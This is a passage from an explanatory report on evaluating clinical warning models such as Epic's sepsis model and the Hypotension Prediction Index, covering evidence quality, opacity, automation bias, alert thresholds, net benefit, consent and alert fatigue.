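Even researchers who use the same definition can disagree about when sepsis began. *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* (2024) applied three readings of the Sepsis-3 definition to one US intensive care database. The number of admissions counted as sepsis ranged from 867 to 2,178. Changing the onset time shifted the AUROC by up to 6%, while choosing the best type of model raised it by 1–5%. A developer could therefore raise the AUROC as much by choosing a convenient onset time as by building a better model.

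The standard sepsis definitions also have to be checked against reference labels. *Ground truth labels challenge the validity of sepsis consensus definitions* (Lindner, Schamoni and colleagues, 2022) made this comparison for Sepsis-3 and its predecessors in critically ill patients. The definitions had a specificity of about 92% but a sensitivity of only about 55%, mainly because they marked the onset late or not at all.

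Clinicians would often treat sepsis well before its official onset. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (2025), Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues showed 153 clinicians at three US medical centres descriptions based on eight real sepsis cases. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8). An alert four hours before the official onset would therefore come three hours after the average time at which these clinicians would have started treatment.

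Eight cases is a small sample, and a clinician reading a prepared description has fewer distractions than one looking after a full ward. In Kamran and colleagues' data, which used a different definition of sepsis, doctors who ordered antibiotics did so a median of only 55 minutes before the patient met the criteria, although a quarter did so more than 11 hours before. The seven hours may be closer to what clinicians would do if they gave every patient their full attention. If so, a well-timed alert could make up some of the difference, but only if developers trained the model to predict when treatment should start.

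Sepsis-3 labels also leave out patients whose sepsis everyone missed, because the definition requires both a culture and antibiotics. A model trained on these labels partly learns when doctors decide to treat. An evaluation that uses them can't count the untreated cases, where a warning might have done the most good.

### Why accuracy varies between hospitals

In the nine-hospital study described by the University of Michigan, Epic's first model was less accurate in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients, or more patients with several illnesses at once. These characteristics tend to occur together, and nine hospitals are too few to show which matters most. The researchers suggested that such models may be most useful in hospitals with less severely ill patients.

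The second version follows a similar pattern. Wong and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.85 at the two single specialist centres, and 0.90 and 0.92 at the two sites that included community hospitals or safety-net hospitals, which serve many uninsured patients. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so Michigan would have missed well over 40% of its cases if it had used Emory's threshold.

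Accuracy varies just as much within one organisation. In Dutta and colleagues' silent test, the AUROC for predicting Sepsis-3 within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The overall AUROC of 0.89 per visit is high largely because many of the comparisons were easy. About two thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, only 0.3% of whom had sepsis. A model can rank most of them below a seriously ill inpatient even if it is poor at detecting sepsis itself. Among people admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75.

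The fall in Berlin probably has several causes. The Berlin records didn't include cultures, so Do and colleagues inferred infection from at least three days of antibiotics and may have mislabelled some patients. Hospitals also differ in when they test, treat and enter results. The model's inputs included a marker for whether each measurement was missing. Such markers can reflect a hospital's testing habits as well as the patient's condition, so a model that has learned one hospital's habits may predict less accurately at another.

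At a threshold that gave 80% sensitivity in each place, patients without sepsis would have set off about 6 alerts a day in the US data and 13 in Berlin. Muting repeat alerts for four hours would have reduced these to between one and two a day in the US data and between three and four in Berlin.

### Testing a system before anyone acts on it

For each patient who had the event, an evaluator should first find the earliest sign that anyone suspected the problem, and count only the scores before it. Orders for tests and treatments are the easiest sign to find in a record, but they are imperfect because some tests are routine and doctors often become worried before they order anything. It helps to report results separately with the first test and the first treatment as the cutoff, and to have clinicians read a sample of the notes.

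The evaluation should include every score the system would have produced, each calculated only from data available at the time. For example, if a nurse measures a pulse at 10:00 but enters it at 11:30, a test on old records may wrongly use that pulse in the 10:15 score. The period in which an alert counts as correct should match the period in which early action can help.

*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, a simulated trial of models that learn which treatment to recommend, found that dividing old records into regular time steps can produce models that adapt poorly to the irregular timing of real care. Testing the models on records divided in the same way doesn't reveal this weakness.

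Running the model silently at the hospital that will use it deals with both problems, because the model receives live data as they arrive. Dutta and colleagues trained Epic's model on their own hospitals' records from early 2023, then ran it silently in 2024 with the same version and settings. A hospital should test the exact version it plans to use.

Running a model silently is harder where staff already depend on an older system. Because of this, Wong and colleagues couldn't hide both versions of Epic's model, so they ran the old one silently after the new one had gone live. A hospital could instead keep the old alerts on while the new model runs silently. The old alerts would still affect when staff recognised sepsis, but the new model's alerts couldn't prompt diagnoses that then counted as its correct predictions.

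The test has to run long enough to include a reasonable number of cases. The invented hospital in the first section had a measured sensitivity of 60%, but with only 50 cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. With 400 cases, the range would narrow to 55% to 65%. At a base rate of 5%, that would take about 8,000 stays. A hospital that wants separate results for its wards and intensive care unit needs enough cases in each.

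The results should include lead time and missed cases, because an AUROC shows neither. A fuller report from the invented hospital might look like this.

| Patients who had the event | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged before staff suspected anything | 12 |
| Flagged only after staff suspected it | 18 |
| Not flagged, but staff recognised it promptly | 16 |
| Not flagged, and staff recognised it late | 4 |
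| All | 50 |

Sensitivity before recognition is 24%, not 60%, and only 12 of the 100 alerts gave staff an early and correct warning. To find patients like the last four, the hospital would have to look beyond its usual labels, for example by reviewing the records of people who died or moved to intensive care unexpectedly. Only the lead time for the 12 patients in the first row matters. Because the alerts were hidden, it measures how long after the alert staff noticed the problem unaided, which is the most time an alert could have saved.

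## Relying on a model that users cannot inspect

Running a system silently, with its alerts hidden from staff, shows how often it is right across thousands of patients. But a nurse who receives an alert needs to know whether it is right about her patient, and she usually can't see how the model arrived at the score.

### Why early alerts make users more dependent

Suppose 15% of a system's sepsis alerts are correct. If the alerts come after symptoms begin, perhaps 80% of the flagged patients with sepsis look ill, compared with 20% of those without it. A nurse who checks the patient can put the chance of sepsis at 41% if the patient looks ill and 4% if the patient looks well. If the alerts come before symptoms, about 20% of both groups look ill for unrelated reasons, so the chance stays at 15% however the patient looks.

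A clinician can still order a blood test for a patient without symptoms, but she has only the model's score for judging whether the test is worthwhile. She also gets little practice at spotting the model's mistakes, because when a treated patient stays well, the treatment may have worked or the alarm may have been false.

Knowing what raised the score would help a nurse interpret the alert. If the score rose because a colleague had ordered antibiotics, the nurse would know that the alert only reflected the colleague's suspicion.

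### Secrecy and complexity

Some models are opaque because the supplier keeps the formula secret, usually to stop competitors from copying it. Others are too complex to understand. A neural network may combine millions of numbers, and even a doctor who had all of them couldn't follow how it reached a score.

If users can't inspect a model because its formula is secret, the supplier can publish the formula or let independent researchers examine it under a confidentiality agreement. If the model is too complex to understand, disclosure does little. The options then are to build a simpler model, add software that explains each score, or test the model's behaviour so thoroughly that its workings matter less. Buyers should work out which problem they have, because a chart of the "top factors" behind each alert may make a complex model easier to follow but doesn't let anyone check a secret one.

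### The Hypotension Prediction Index

Anaesthetics and blood loss can lower a patient's blood pressure during surgery, and patients whose pressure falls too far have more kidney and heart damage afterwards. Anaesthetists watch the mean arterial pressure, the average over each heartbeat, and usually try to keep it at 65 mmHg or above. The Hypotension Prediction Index, developed by the device company Edwards Lifesciences, analyses the shape of the pressure wave and displays a number from 0 to 100. A higher number means the pressure is more likely to fall below 65 mmHg for at least a minute, and the standard alarm sounds when the number reaches 85.

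The index is secret but not especially complex. It uses logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted inputs. The developers chose 23 inputs from more than 2.6 million candidates and have not published which ones.

In 2018 Feras Hatib and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.95 for predicting low blood pressure five minutes ahead. Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated Due to Selection*, thought this was implausibly high. On the published curve, some threshold would catch more than 60% of events with practically no false alarms, which is hard to believe when a surgeon may cut a blood vessel at any moment.

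They found a likely cause in the paper's description of its data. For the cases, the developers took readings from a few minutes before the pressure fell below 65, whatever the pressure was at the time. For the non-cases, they took readings only from the middle of half-hour periods in which the pressure stayed above 75. Any reading below 75 therefore came from a patient who was about to have low pressure. A model could classify all of those readings correctly from the current pressure alone.

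In figures that the maker's side later published, only 18% of patients with a pressure of exactly 72 fell below 65 within 15 minutes. The original selection would have left out the other 82%, so an alarm at 72 would have seemed right every time.

Enevoldsen and Vistisen argued that the index should have to outperform the current blood pressure, which the anaesthetist can already see. Only one of the eight later studies they found had made that comparison. The index did better (0.93 against 0.81), but its curve had the same suspicious shape. In a study that avoided the selection problem, the index had an AUROC of 0.77, though there were only 77 events.

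The maker's side replied in 2024 with *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches* (Davies, Sessler and colleagues), which reanalysed data from 2,022 patients. Five of the 14 authors worked for Edwards, and eight others, or their institutions, had received fees or research funding from it. This time the team used every reading outside the low-pressure episodes and tracked what happened next. The index's AUROC for predictions five minutes ahead fell only from 0.957 to 0.923, so the selection of readings had not created most of its apparent accuracy. However, the patient's current blood pressure scored slightly higher than the index, at 0.932.

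Davies and colleagues gave several reasons for still preferring the index. They argued that the pressure's high AUROC is unremarkable because anything measured repeatedly predicts itself well, as heart rate did in the same data. That explains the result but doesn't make it less useful to an anaesthetist. They also pointed out that at a pressure of 75 the index could be anywhere from 7 to 98, so it isn't just the pressure on another scale. But the extremes of over four million readings are weak evidence of how often the two disagree. *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* (2025) cites a study of 100 patients in which the rank correlation between the index and the pressure was 0.99, so the two put readings in almost the same order.

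Their best argument was about overtreatment. An anaesthetist who treated every pressure of 72 would be wrong 82% of the time, and the drugs that raise blood pressure have risks. But the index's standard alarm has much the same problem. *Hypotension prediction index is equally effective in predicting*, a 2024 observational study, found a PPV of 31.9% for the index and 32.9% for an alarm at 72.

Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025), in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, compared alarms based on the index with alarms based on mean arterial pressure, as anaesthetists would encounter them. Three of the researchers had also signed the maker's reply. The study used recordings from 91 operations in which the staff hadn't seen the index, and counted an alert as correct if it stayed on until the pressure fell below 65 mmHg.

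| Alert | PPV | Average warning when correct | Events missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index at 85 or above for 40 seconds | 56% | 2.6 minutes | 1.1% |
| Index at 85 or above | 31% | 2.4 minutes | 1.1% |
| Pressure below 72 | 27% | 2.2 minutes | 0.8% |
| Pressure below 75 | 20% | 3.5 minutes | 3.0% |

The index looks much better in the top row, which describes the pop-up message that the monitor shows when a high value persists. Most of the difference disappeared when Rellum and colleagues made the pressure alarm wait 40 seconds too, so the advantage seems to come from the delay, which any monitor could include. The warnings also gave only two and a half minutes' notice, which is enough time to give a drug but much less than the 5 to 15 minutes over which researchers usually report the index's accuracy.

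### What trials of the index found

The largest trial, *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned 917 patients at 28 hospitals to usual care or to treatment whenever the index passed 80. Moderate or severe kidney injury occurred in 6.1% of the index group and 7.0% of the usual-care group. The relative risk was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.49), so the trial doesn't rule out a meaningful benefit or harm. Overall complications were slightly more common in the index group (31.9% against 29.7%), but this difference could also be due to chance.

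The researchers didn't record blood pressure during the operations or how closely staff followed the protocol, so the trial can't show whether the alerts failed to prevent low blood pressure or whether preventing it failed to protect the kidneys.

A pooled analysis that includes this trial points towards the second explanation. *Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes* (Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues, 2025) combined eight trials with 1,534 patients. In the trials that measured it, patients in the index groups spent about 20 fewer minutes with low blood pressure. Kidney injury, complications, deaths and length of stay didn't differ significantly. The 20 minutes may be an overestimate, because staff knew which patients were in the index group and may have watched their blood pressure more closely.

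Smaller trials fit this pattern. *Year in Review 2025* describes a trial of 150 lung surgery patients in which using the index reduced low blood pressure, but kidney injury occurred in 5 of 75 patients with the index and 3 of 71 without it. *The Effect of Using Hypotension Prediction Index to Reduce Intraoperative Hypotension* (2026) reports the most favourable result, from a trial of 96 women having planned caesareans. The index group had much less low blood pressure and less nausea, which matters to patients who are awake during the operation. However, the index group wore a finger cuff that measures blood pressure continuously, so some of the benefit may have come from better measurement.

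Passos, Melo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the numbers*, suggest that low pressure may often be a sign of a frail patient or a difficult operation more than a cause of kidney damage. They also note that the index group in the largest trial received more drugs to raise blood pressure, which may affect the kidneys' own circulation. The American College of Cardiology's *Complications After Noncardiac Surgery Not Improved With Personalized Perioperative BP Management* (2025) reports that two other large trials, which tested different ways to manage blood pressure during surgery, also found no improvement in outcomes. However, Passos and colleagues cite a 2017 trial in which high-risk patients had fewer organ problems when doctors matched the target to each patient's normal pressure. The index may therefore use the wrong threshold for many people.

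Edwards began its own randomised trial. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) SMART-BP Trial* lists it as terminated, with 407 patients enrolled, and gives no reason or results. A Dutch trial, whose plan Mulder, Florax and colleagues published in 2026 as *Comparison of a mean arterial pressure alarm to the hypotension prediction index*, should be more informative about the index itself. It is randomly assigning 142 patients to an alarm from the index or a plain alarm at a mean arterial pressure of 72 mmHg, with part of the screen covered so that the anaesthetist doesn't know which one has sounded.

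Critics found the flaw in the index's evidence without the secret formula, once they had a clear account of how the developers had chosen their data and a comparison with the obvious alternative. Publishing the 23 inputs would still have helped, because outsiders cannot check Davies and colleagues' statement that the pressure itself isn't among them.

### Whether explanations protect users

Some software is designed to explain a model's advice to users who can't follow the model itself. For an X-ray, the explanation is often a heat map that colours the areas that most influenced the result. The map is meant to help doctors notice and reject advice based on the wrong part of the picture.

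Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the US. Each saw descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with sudden breathing failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some cases came with advice from a reasonably accurate model, and others with advice from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. A random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

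| Advice | Change in accuracy from 73% unaided |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | up 2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with heat maps | up 4.4 points |
| Biased model | down 11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | down 9.1 points |

The biased model's heat maps often highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, but they didn't significantly protect the clinicians from being misled. The 95% confidence interval for the maps' effect ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a moderate benefit is possible. Two thirds of the participants hadn't known that such models could be systematically biased, and people with more training might use the maps better. The maps also show only which parts of the image influenced the model's output, and that output can be wrong even when it is based on the lungs.

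Later reviews describe similar results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) covers an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a map, though the second gain could be due to chance. Another experiment compared three types of explanation by asking 118 non-experts to rate their understanding, trust and satisfaction. Explanations that showed how an image would have to change for the model to give a different answer did best, but a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer could also raise all three ratings. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 57 studies, including two in which clinicians relied on the AI as much as before despite added explanations or better integration into their work.

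Most of this research uses images, which a clinician can check for herself. An explanation of a sepsis alert might list a rising pulse and a recent antibiotic order. The antibiotic order could reveal that the model depends on doctors' orders, but a nurse can't tell from a list of ordinary readings whether the model has weighed them correctly.

### Automation bias and loss of skill

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) divides these mistakes into errors of commission, where someone follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the machine didn't prompt them. Errors of omission are easy to overlook with warning systems. A nurse who would once have worried about a patient may relax because no alert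 has come, even though Epic's first sepsis model, for example, missed two thirds of cases.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The radiologists often followed wrong suggestions even though they could see the mammograms themselves. Real products may be wrong less often, which could make their errors less harmful or harder to notice.

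People can also trust a system too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites studies in which clinicians dismissed alerts, or trusted a system much less after seeing it make one error, even though it was performing as expected. Telling staff to be more sceptical would therefore prevent some mistakes but cause others.

Long use of a system may also weaken the skills people need to check it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had started using AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

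The researchers suggest that doctors who had grown used to the AI's prompts searched less carefully without them. That is plausible, but the study can't prove it. Only 19 doctors took part, all experienced, and the two groups of patients came from different periods. The doctors were also busier in the later period, with 1,382 colonoscopies including those done with AI. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before AI was introduced. Loss of skill wouldn't obviously explain that, but heavier workloads or healthier patients would.

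There is much stronger evidence that AI helps while it is switched on. Saeed Soleymanjahi and colleagues (2024) pooled 44 randomised trials and found adenomas in 44.7% of patients examined with AI and 36.7% of those examined without it. If the AI is always available, some loss of unaided skill may be acceptable. That loss matters more for a hospital warning system, because staff must manage when the software fails and notice the patients it misses. A hospital could measure the loss by checking how quickly staff recognise sepsis in patients who never set off an alert, before and after the system arrives.

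### If trials show that a model works

Some researchers think that nobody should use an opaque model for serious decisions if a readable one would do. Cynthia Rudin made this case in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019). She argued that an added explanation can't match the model in every case, because if it did, it could replace the model. She also argued that for records made up of meaningful items, such as age and blood results, simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones.

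Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) found that a model predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real because hospitals had treated those patients more intensively, but a hospital that used the score to decide whom to send home could have killed some of them. Because the researchers could read the model, they could see the asthma term and remove it. An accuracy test would have missed the problem because the predictions were correct for patients who got the usual intensive care.

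In response to the general demand for explanations, Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine should judge a model by careful tests in the setting where doctors will use it. Doctors already trust aspirin and lithium because studies have shown what the drugs do. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand lithium. London also argued that an explanation can make people overconfident in a model that nobody has tested properly.

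Both sides would reject a model that has neither a readable formula nor a good trial, but they disagree about how well a trial's results apply elsewhere. A drug is chemically the same in every hospital, while a model's inputs depend on local habits. The second version of Epic's sepsis model, for example, needed very different thresholds at Michigan and Emory. Drug trials also measure both harm and benefit, while most studies of warning systems measure only accuracy. London's comparison therefore supports only opaque models that have passed a trial measuring patients' outcomes in hospitals like the buyer's, and few have. Where a readable model is nearly as accurate, staff lose little by choosing it and can check it for mistakes that a trial was too small to detect.

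### What suppliers must disclose

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that a health professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. In January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) replaced its 2022 guidance on the exemption. The new version is more lenient, for instance towards software that offers a single recommendation when only one would be medically appropriate. Software for time-critical decisions still doesn't qualify, because users wouldn't have time to review the reasoning. Software that analyses a signal such as the arterial pressure wave doesn't qualify either.

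A regulator can authorise a model as a medical device without making the model public. The FDA authorised the Hypotension Prediction Index in 2018, and the index's inputs are still secret. FDA reviewers can ask for more information than a hospital can, so their decision gives the hospital some assurance, but the hospital can't repeat their checks.

Since January 2025, a separate US rule has required suppliers of certified electronic record systems to give users 31 items of information about each predictive model they supply, including its purpose, training data, and test performance. The rule doesn't require them to disclose the formula. In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing these "model card" requirements to reduce the burden on suppliers. A hospital can write the same items into its contract rather than depend on the rule.

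The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is part of a medical device that needs approval from an outside assessor. Suppliers must state the system's purpose, accuracy and known limitations, and design it so that staff can interpret and override its output. The act specifically requires that the people overseeing a system can remain aware of automation bias. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028. For other high-risk systems, such as software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, it proposed a delay from August 2026 to December 2027.

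None of these rules requires a supplier to show users that its model performs better than a simple alternative. That comparison was missing for the Hypotension Prediction Index. A hospital buying a model can ask the supplier for it. The contract can also give the hospital the right to export every score with the data used to calculate it, let outside researchers test the model, and publish the results.

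## Setting the alert threshold and the response

Once a hospital has chosen a model, it has to set the score that triggers an alert and decide how staff should respond. These decisions depend on each other because a risk high enough to justify an extra pulse check may be much too low to justify surgery.

### When a risk is high enough to act on

Suppose a patient has a probability p of having the event. If she is going to have it, acting now brings a benefit B compared with waiting until staff would have noticed. If she isn't, acting does harm H. The expected benefit is p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × H, so acting is worthwhile when:

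p > H ÷ (H + B)

If B is nine times H, staff should act when the risk exceeds 10%. If acting early works no better than acting later, B is zero and no risk is high enough to justify acting early.

Few doctors could put numbers on H and B directly. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a doctor who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. Her threshold is 10%, which implies that she considers missing a cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *Decision curve analysis revisited*, which derives the same rule, notes that this balance is typically subjective and varies between clinicians and between patients.

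For a drug whose side effects can happen to anyone who takes it, *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) calculates the treatment threshold by dividing the added risk of harm by the share of events that the drug prevents. In the ARTESiA trial, apixaban prevented 37% of strokes and clots and added 0.77 percentage points a year to the risk of major bleeding. By this method, a patient who thinks a bleed is as bad as a stroke should take apixaban only if her stroke risk is above 2.1% a year. If she thinks a bleed is half as bad, the threshold is 1.0%. The risk in the trial's comparison group was 1.24%, so the right choice depended on how bad each patient considered a bleed compared with a stroke.

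The rule only works with real probabilities. Epic's second sepsis model produces scores from 0 to 100, but Tuttle and colleagues point out that these aren't absolute risks. To estimate the risk at each score, a hospital has to run the model silently and count how many patients near that score develop sepsis.

### Net benefit

*Net benefit*, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), applies the same reasoning to all of a system's alerts at once:

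net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of true detections, FP the number of false alarms, n the number of people monitored, and p the risk at which one would act. At a p of 10%, nine false alarms cancel out one true detection. Acting on no one has a net benefit of zero, and a useful system should have a higher net benefit than acting on no one or acting on everyone.

In Andrew Wong and colleagues' 2021 test of Epic's first model, 843 of 38,455 hospital stays had a correct alert and 6,128 had a false one. The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 stays.

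| Risk at which one would act | Act on alerts | Act on everyone | Act on no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 | 17.2 | 0 |
| 8% | 8.1 | −14.8 | 0 |
| 10% | 4.2 | −37.4 | 0 |
| 15% | −6.2 | −98.4 | 0 |

For someone who would act at a 10% risk of sepsis, following the alerts is worth as much as finding about four true cases per 1,000 stays with no false alarms. Following them is better than treating everyone or no one only for someone who would act at a risk between about 5.4% and 12.1%. The lower limit is the share of unflagged patients who had sepsis (1,709 of 31,484), so someone who would act at a lower risk should treat them too. The upper limit is the PPV, because above it even the flagged patients aren't at enough risk to treat.

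This calculation overstates the alerts' benefit because it counts all 843 correct ones as useful, when doctors were already treating many of those patients. Only 183 of the patients had not received timely antibiotics. If the other 660 alerts did neither good nor harm, the upper limit falls from 12.1% to 2.9%. That lower figure is probably too low because, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, "timely" included antibiotics given up to three hours after sepsis began, so an alert could have sped up treatment for some of the 660.

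A hospital can also set its threshold too low if it checks only the overall PPV and not the risk of the patients just above the threshold. In the invented hospital from the first section, sending alerts for patients in the middle row too would raise the number of alerts from 100 to 400, but the number of correct ones only from 30 to 45, for a PPV of 11%. A doctor who would act at a 10% risk might think that acceptable, but the 300 extra patients have a risk of only 5%. At her threshold, including them would reduce the net benefit from the equivalent of 22 true detections to fewer than 6.

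### Matching the response to the risk

The same score can justify a mild response but not a severe one, because H is different for each. In Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), a doctor has two thresholds. Below the lower one she neither tests nor treats, between the two she orders a test, and above the higher one she treats without testing. Warning systems need more than two thresholds. The thresholds below are invented, but they follow from the ratios of benefit to harm beside them.

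| Response | Benefit to harm | Act above | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer observation, such as hourly checks | 49 to 1 | 2% | Silent running at the same hospital, and signs that extra checks find problems sooner |
| A confirmatory test | 19 to 1 | 5% | The test's accuracy in people the system flags, who may have no symptoms |
| Treatment that staff can stop, such as antibiotics | 9 to 1 | 10% | A randomised trial of earlier treatment in people as mildly ill |
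| Irreversible treatment, or coercion | 1 to 1 or less | 50% or more | Long trials that count overdiagnosis, and separate confirmation for each person. For coercion, also legal authority and a way to challenge the decision |

Staff can move to stronger responses as they learn more. If an alert has a 12% chance of being right, a positive result on a test with a likelihood ratio of 5 would raise that to about 41%, provided the test's errors are independent of the model's. That could be enough to justify antibiotics, but rarely surgery.

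Sepsis prediction in children shows why the lower responses matter. Children's Hospital Association's *Can AI Predict Sepsis in Children?* describes a study of more than 1.6 million emergency visits in which models predicted sepsis within 48 hours. Their AUROC was above 0.92, but at sensitive thresholds staff would evaluate 45 to 68 children for each one who developed sepsis, a risk of about 2%. "This isn't about pushing a button and launching a full sepsis response," said Elizabeth Alpern, one of the researchers. She suggested closer observation or a later discharge, which fit that level of risk. She also mentioned earlier antibiotics, which would be much harder to justify unless an examination or test first indicated a higher risk.

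Even mild responses have drawbacks. Hourly checks wake patients and take nurses away from others, and an unnecessary test can lead to an unnecessary treatment. A hospital should therefore calculate the net benefit of each response separately. *The continuous net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues, 2024) shows that the results should not simply be added together, because finding a true case is worth more when the response works better. If a lifestyle programme prevents half as many heart attacks as statins do, its net benefit should count half as much.

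### Consent and the right not to be warned

Patients cannot consent separately to each of 96 scores a day, so for observation it is probably enough to tell them that software scores their records and let them object. Treatment requires ordinary consent, and the patient should know that an alert prompted the suggestion and how often such alerts are right. A patient might decide differently on hearing "about one in eight people with this alert has sepsis" than on hearing "the computer thinks you may have sepsis."

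Some people would rather not know their risk of disease. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on human rights and biomedicine gives everyone the right to know what health information others have collected about them, but requires doctors to respect a wish not to know. In the UK, fewer than one in five people with a 50% risk of inheriting Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder, have chosen to take the predictive test.

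The right not to know is easiest to defend when no one can usefully act on the warning. In 2013 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics advised laboratories to check 56 genes for dangerous variants whenever they sequenced a patient's genome, whatever the patient preferred. It argued that doctors could act on these findings and might save lives. A year later, after objections, it recommended that patients be able to opt out.

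Systems should let people choose before monitoring starts whether to be told what it finds, because asking after a finding reveals that there is one. A watch could let its owner turn off each kind of warning separately. On a ward, a patient may not want to hear about every alert but still want nurses to act on them. The right not to know has limits, for example when an infection puts other people at risk.

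### When software may act without a person

The case for letting software act alone is strongest when a person would respond too slowly and a mistake would do little harm. Some insulin pumps meet both conditions. They predict a wearer's blood glucose half an hour ahead, pause insulin if glucose is heading too low, and restart insulin afterwards. Gregory Forlenza and colleagues (2018) had 103 people with type 1 diabetes use a pump with and without this feature for three weeks each. With the feature, participants spent 31% less time with low glucose, and their average glucose didn't rise. A false alarm briefly pauses the wearer's insulin, which is much easier to put right than a severe drop in glucose during sleep.

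Implanted defibrillators are a more dangerous case. They shock or pace the heart when it beats dangerously fast, and a patient who has collapsed can't wait for a doctor to approve treatment. Arthur Moss and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 1,500 patients to different settings. Raising the heart rate that triggered treatment from 170 to 200 beats a minute cut the rate of first unnecessary treatments by 79%. Deaths also fell by 55% (95% confidence interval 15% to 76%), possibly because unnecessary treatment was harmful. These devices respond to a rhythm that has already begun, which is easier than predicting one. Even so, doctors needed a trial to learn that the usual threshold was too low for many patients.

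Antibiotics for a ward patient don't meet the first condition, because a nurse can usually reach the bedside within minutes, and coercion doesn't meet the second. EU data protection law also gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, with exceptions such as explicit consent.

### Alert fatigue

The threshold rule assumes that someone responds to every alert. But people become less responsive when they receive many false or useless alerts, which is called *alert fatigue*. Hospital staff receive many such alerts. Barbara Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded every bedside monitor alarm in five San Francisco intensive care units for 31 days and counted more than 2.5 million alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but there were still 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.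 The researchers checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and found that 89% were false.

Christopher Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours to see how they responded to alarms. About 87% of alarms in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward needed no action. Nurses responded more slowly to an alarm when they had received more of these unnecessary ones in the previous two hours. They may have been busier at those times, so the unnecessary alarms may not explain the whole delay.

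James Bliss and colleagues (1995) varied the share of true alarms in a laboratory experiment. When 25%, 50% or 75% of alarms were true, about nine in ten participants responded to roughly that percentage of all alarms. If nurses in the invented hospital did the same, they would respond to 30% of the original 100 alerts and reach 9 of the 30 true cases. With the lower threshold, they would respond to 11% of 400 alerts and reach 5 of 45. Real nurses should do better because they can check a patient before deciding, but a lower threshold helps little if it makes staff stop checking alerts.

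Repeating alerts seems to reduce clinicians' response to them more than the passage of time does. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied how 112 primary care clinicians responded to reminders in electronic records. Acceptance fell by about 30% with each additional reminder per visit, and also fell as more of the reminders were repeats. But the researchers found no sign that clinicians gradually tired of a newly introduced alert.

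*Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* (2022) reports interviews with 15 nurses, doctors and other clinicians in Pennsylvania. One admitted to dismissing sepsis alerts "just to get it off the screen". Others wanted alerts to come with a clear next step. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* reports that many trainee doctors find sepsis alerts disruptive and unhelpful. But ignoring an alert isn't always a mistake, because a doctor who has just examined the patient may have information that the model lacks.

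### False alarms about tornadoes

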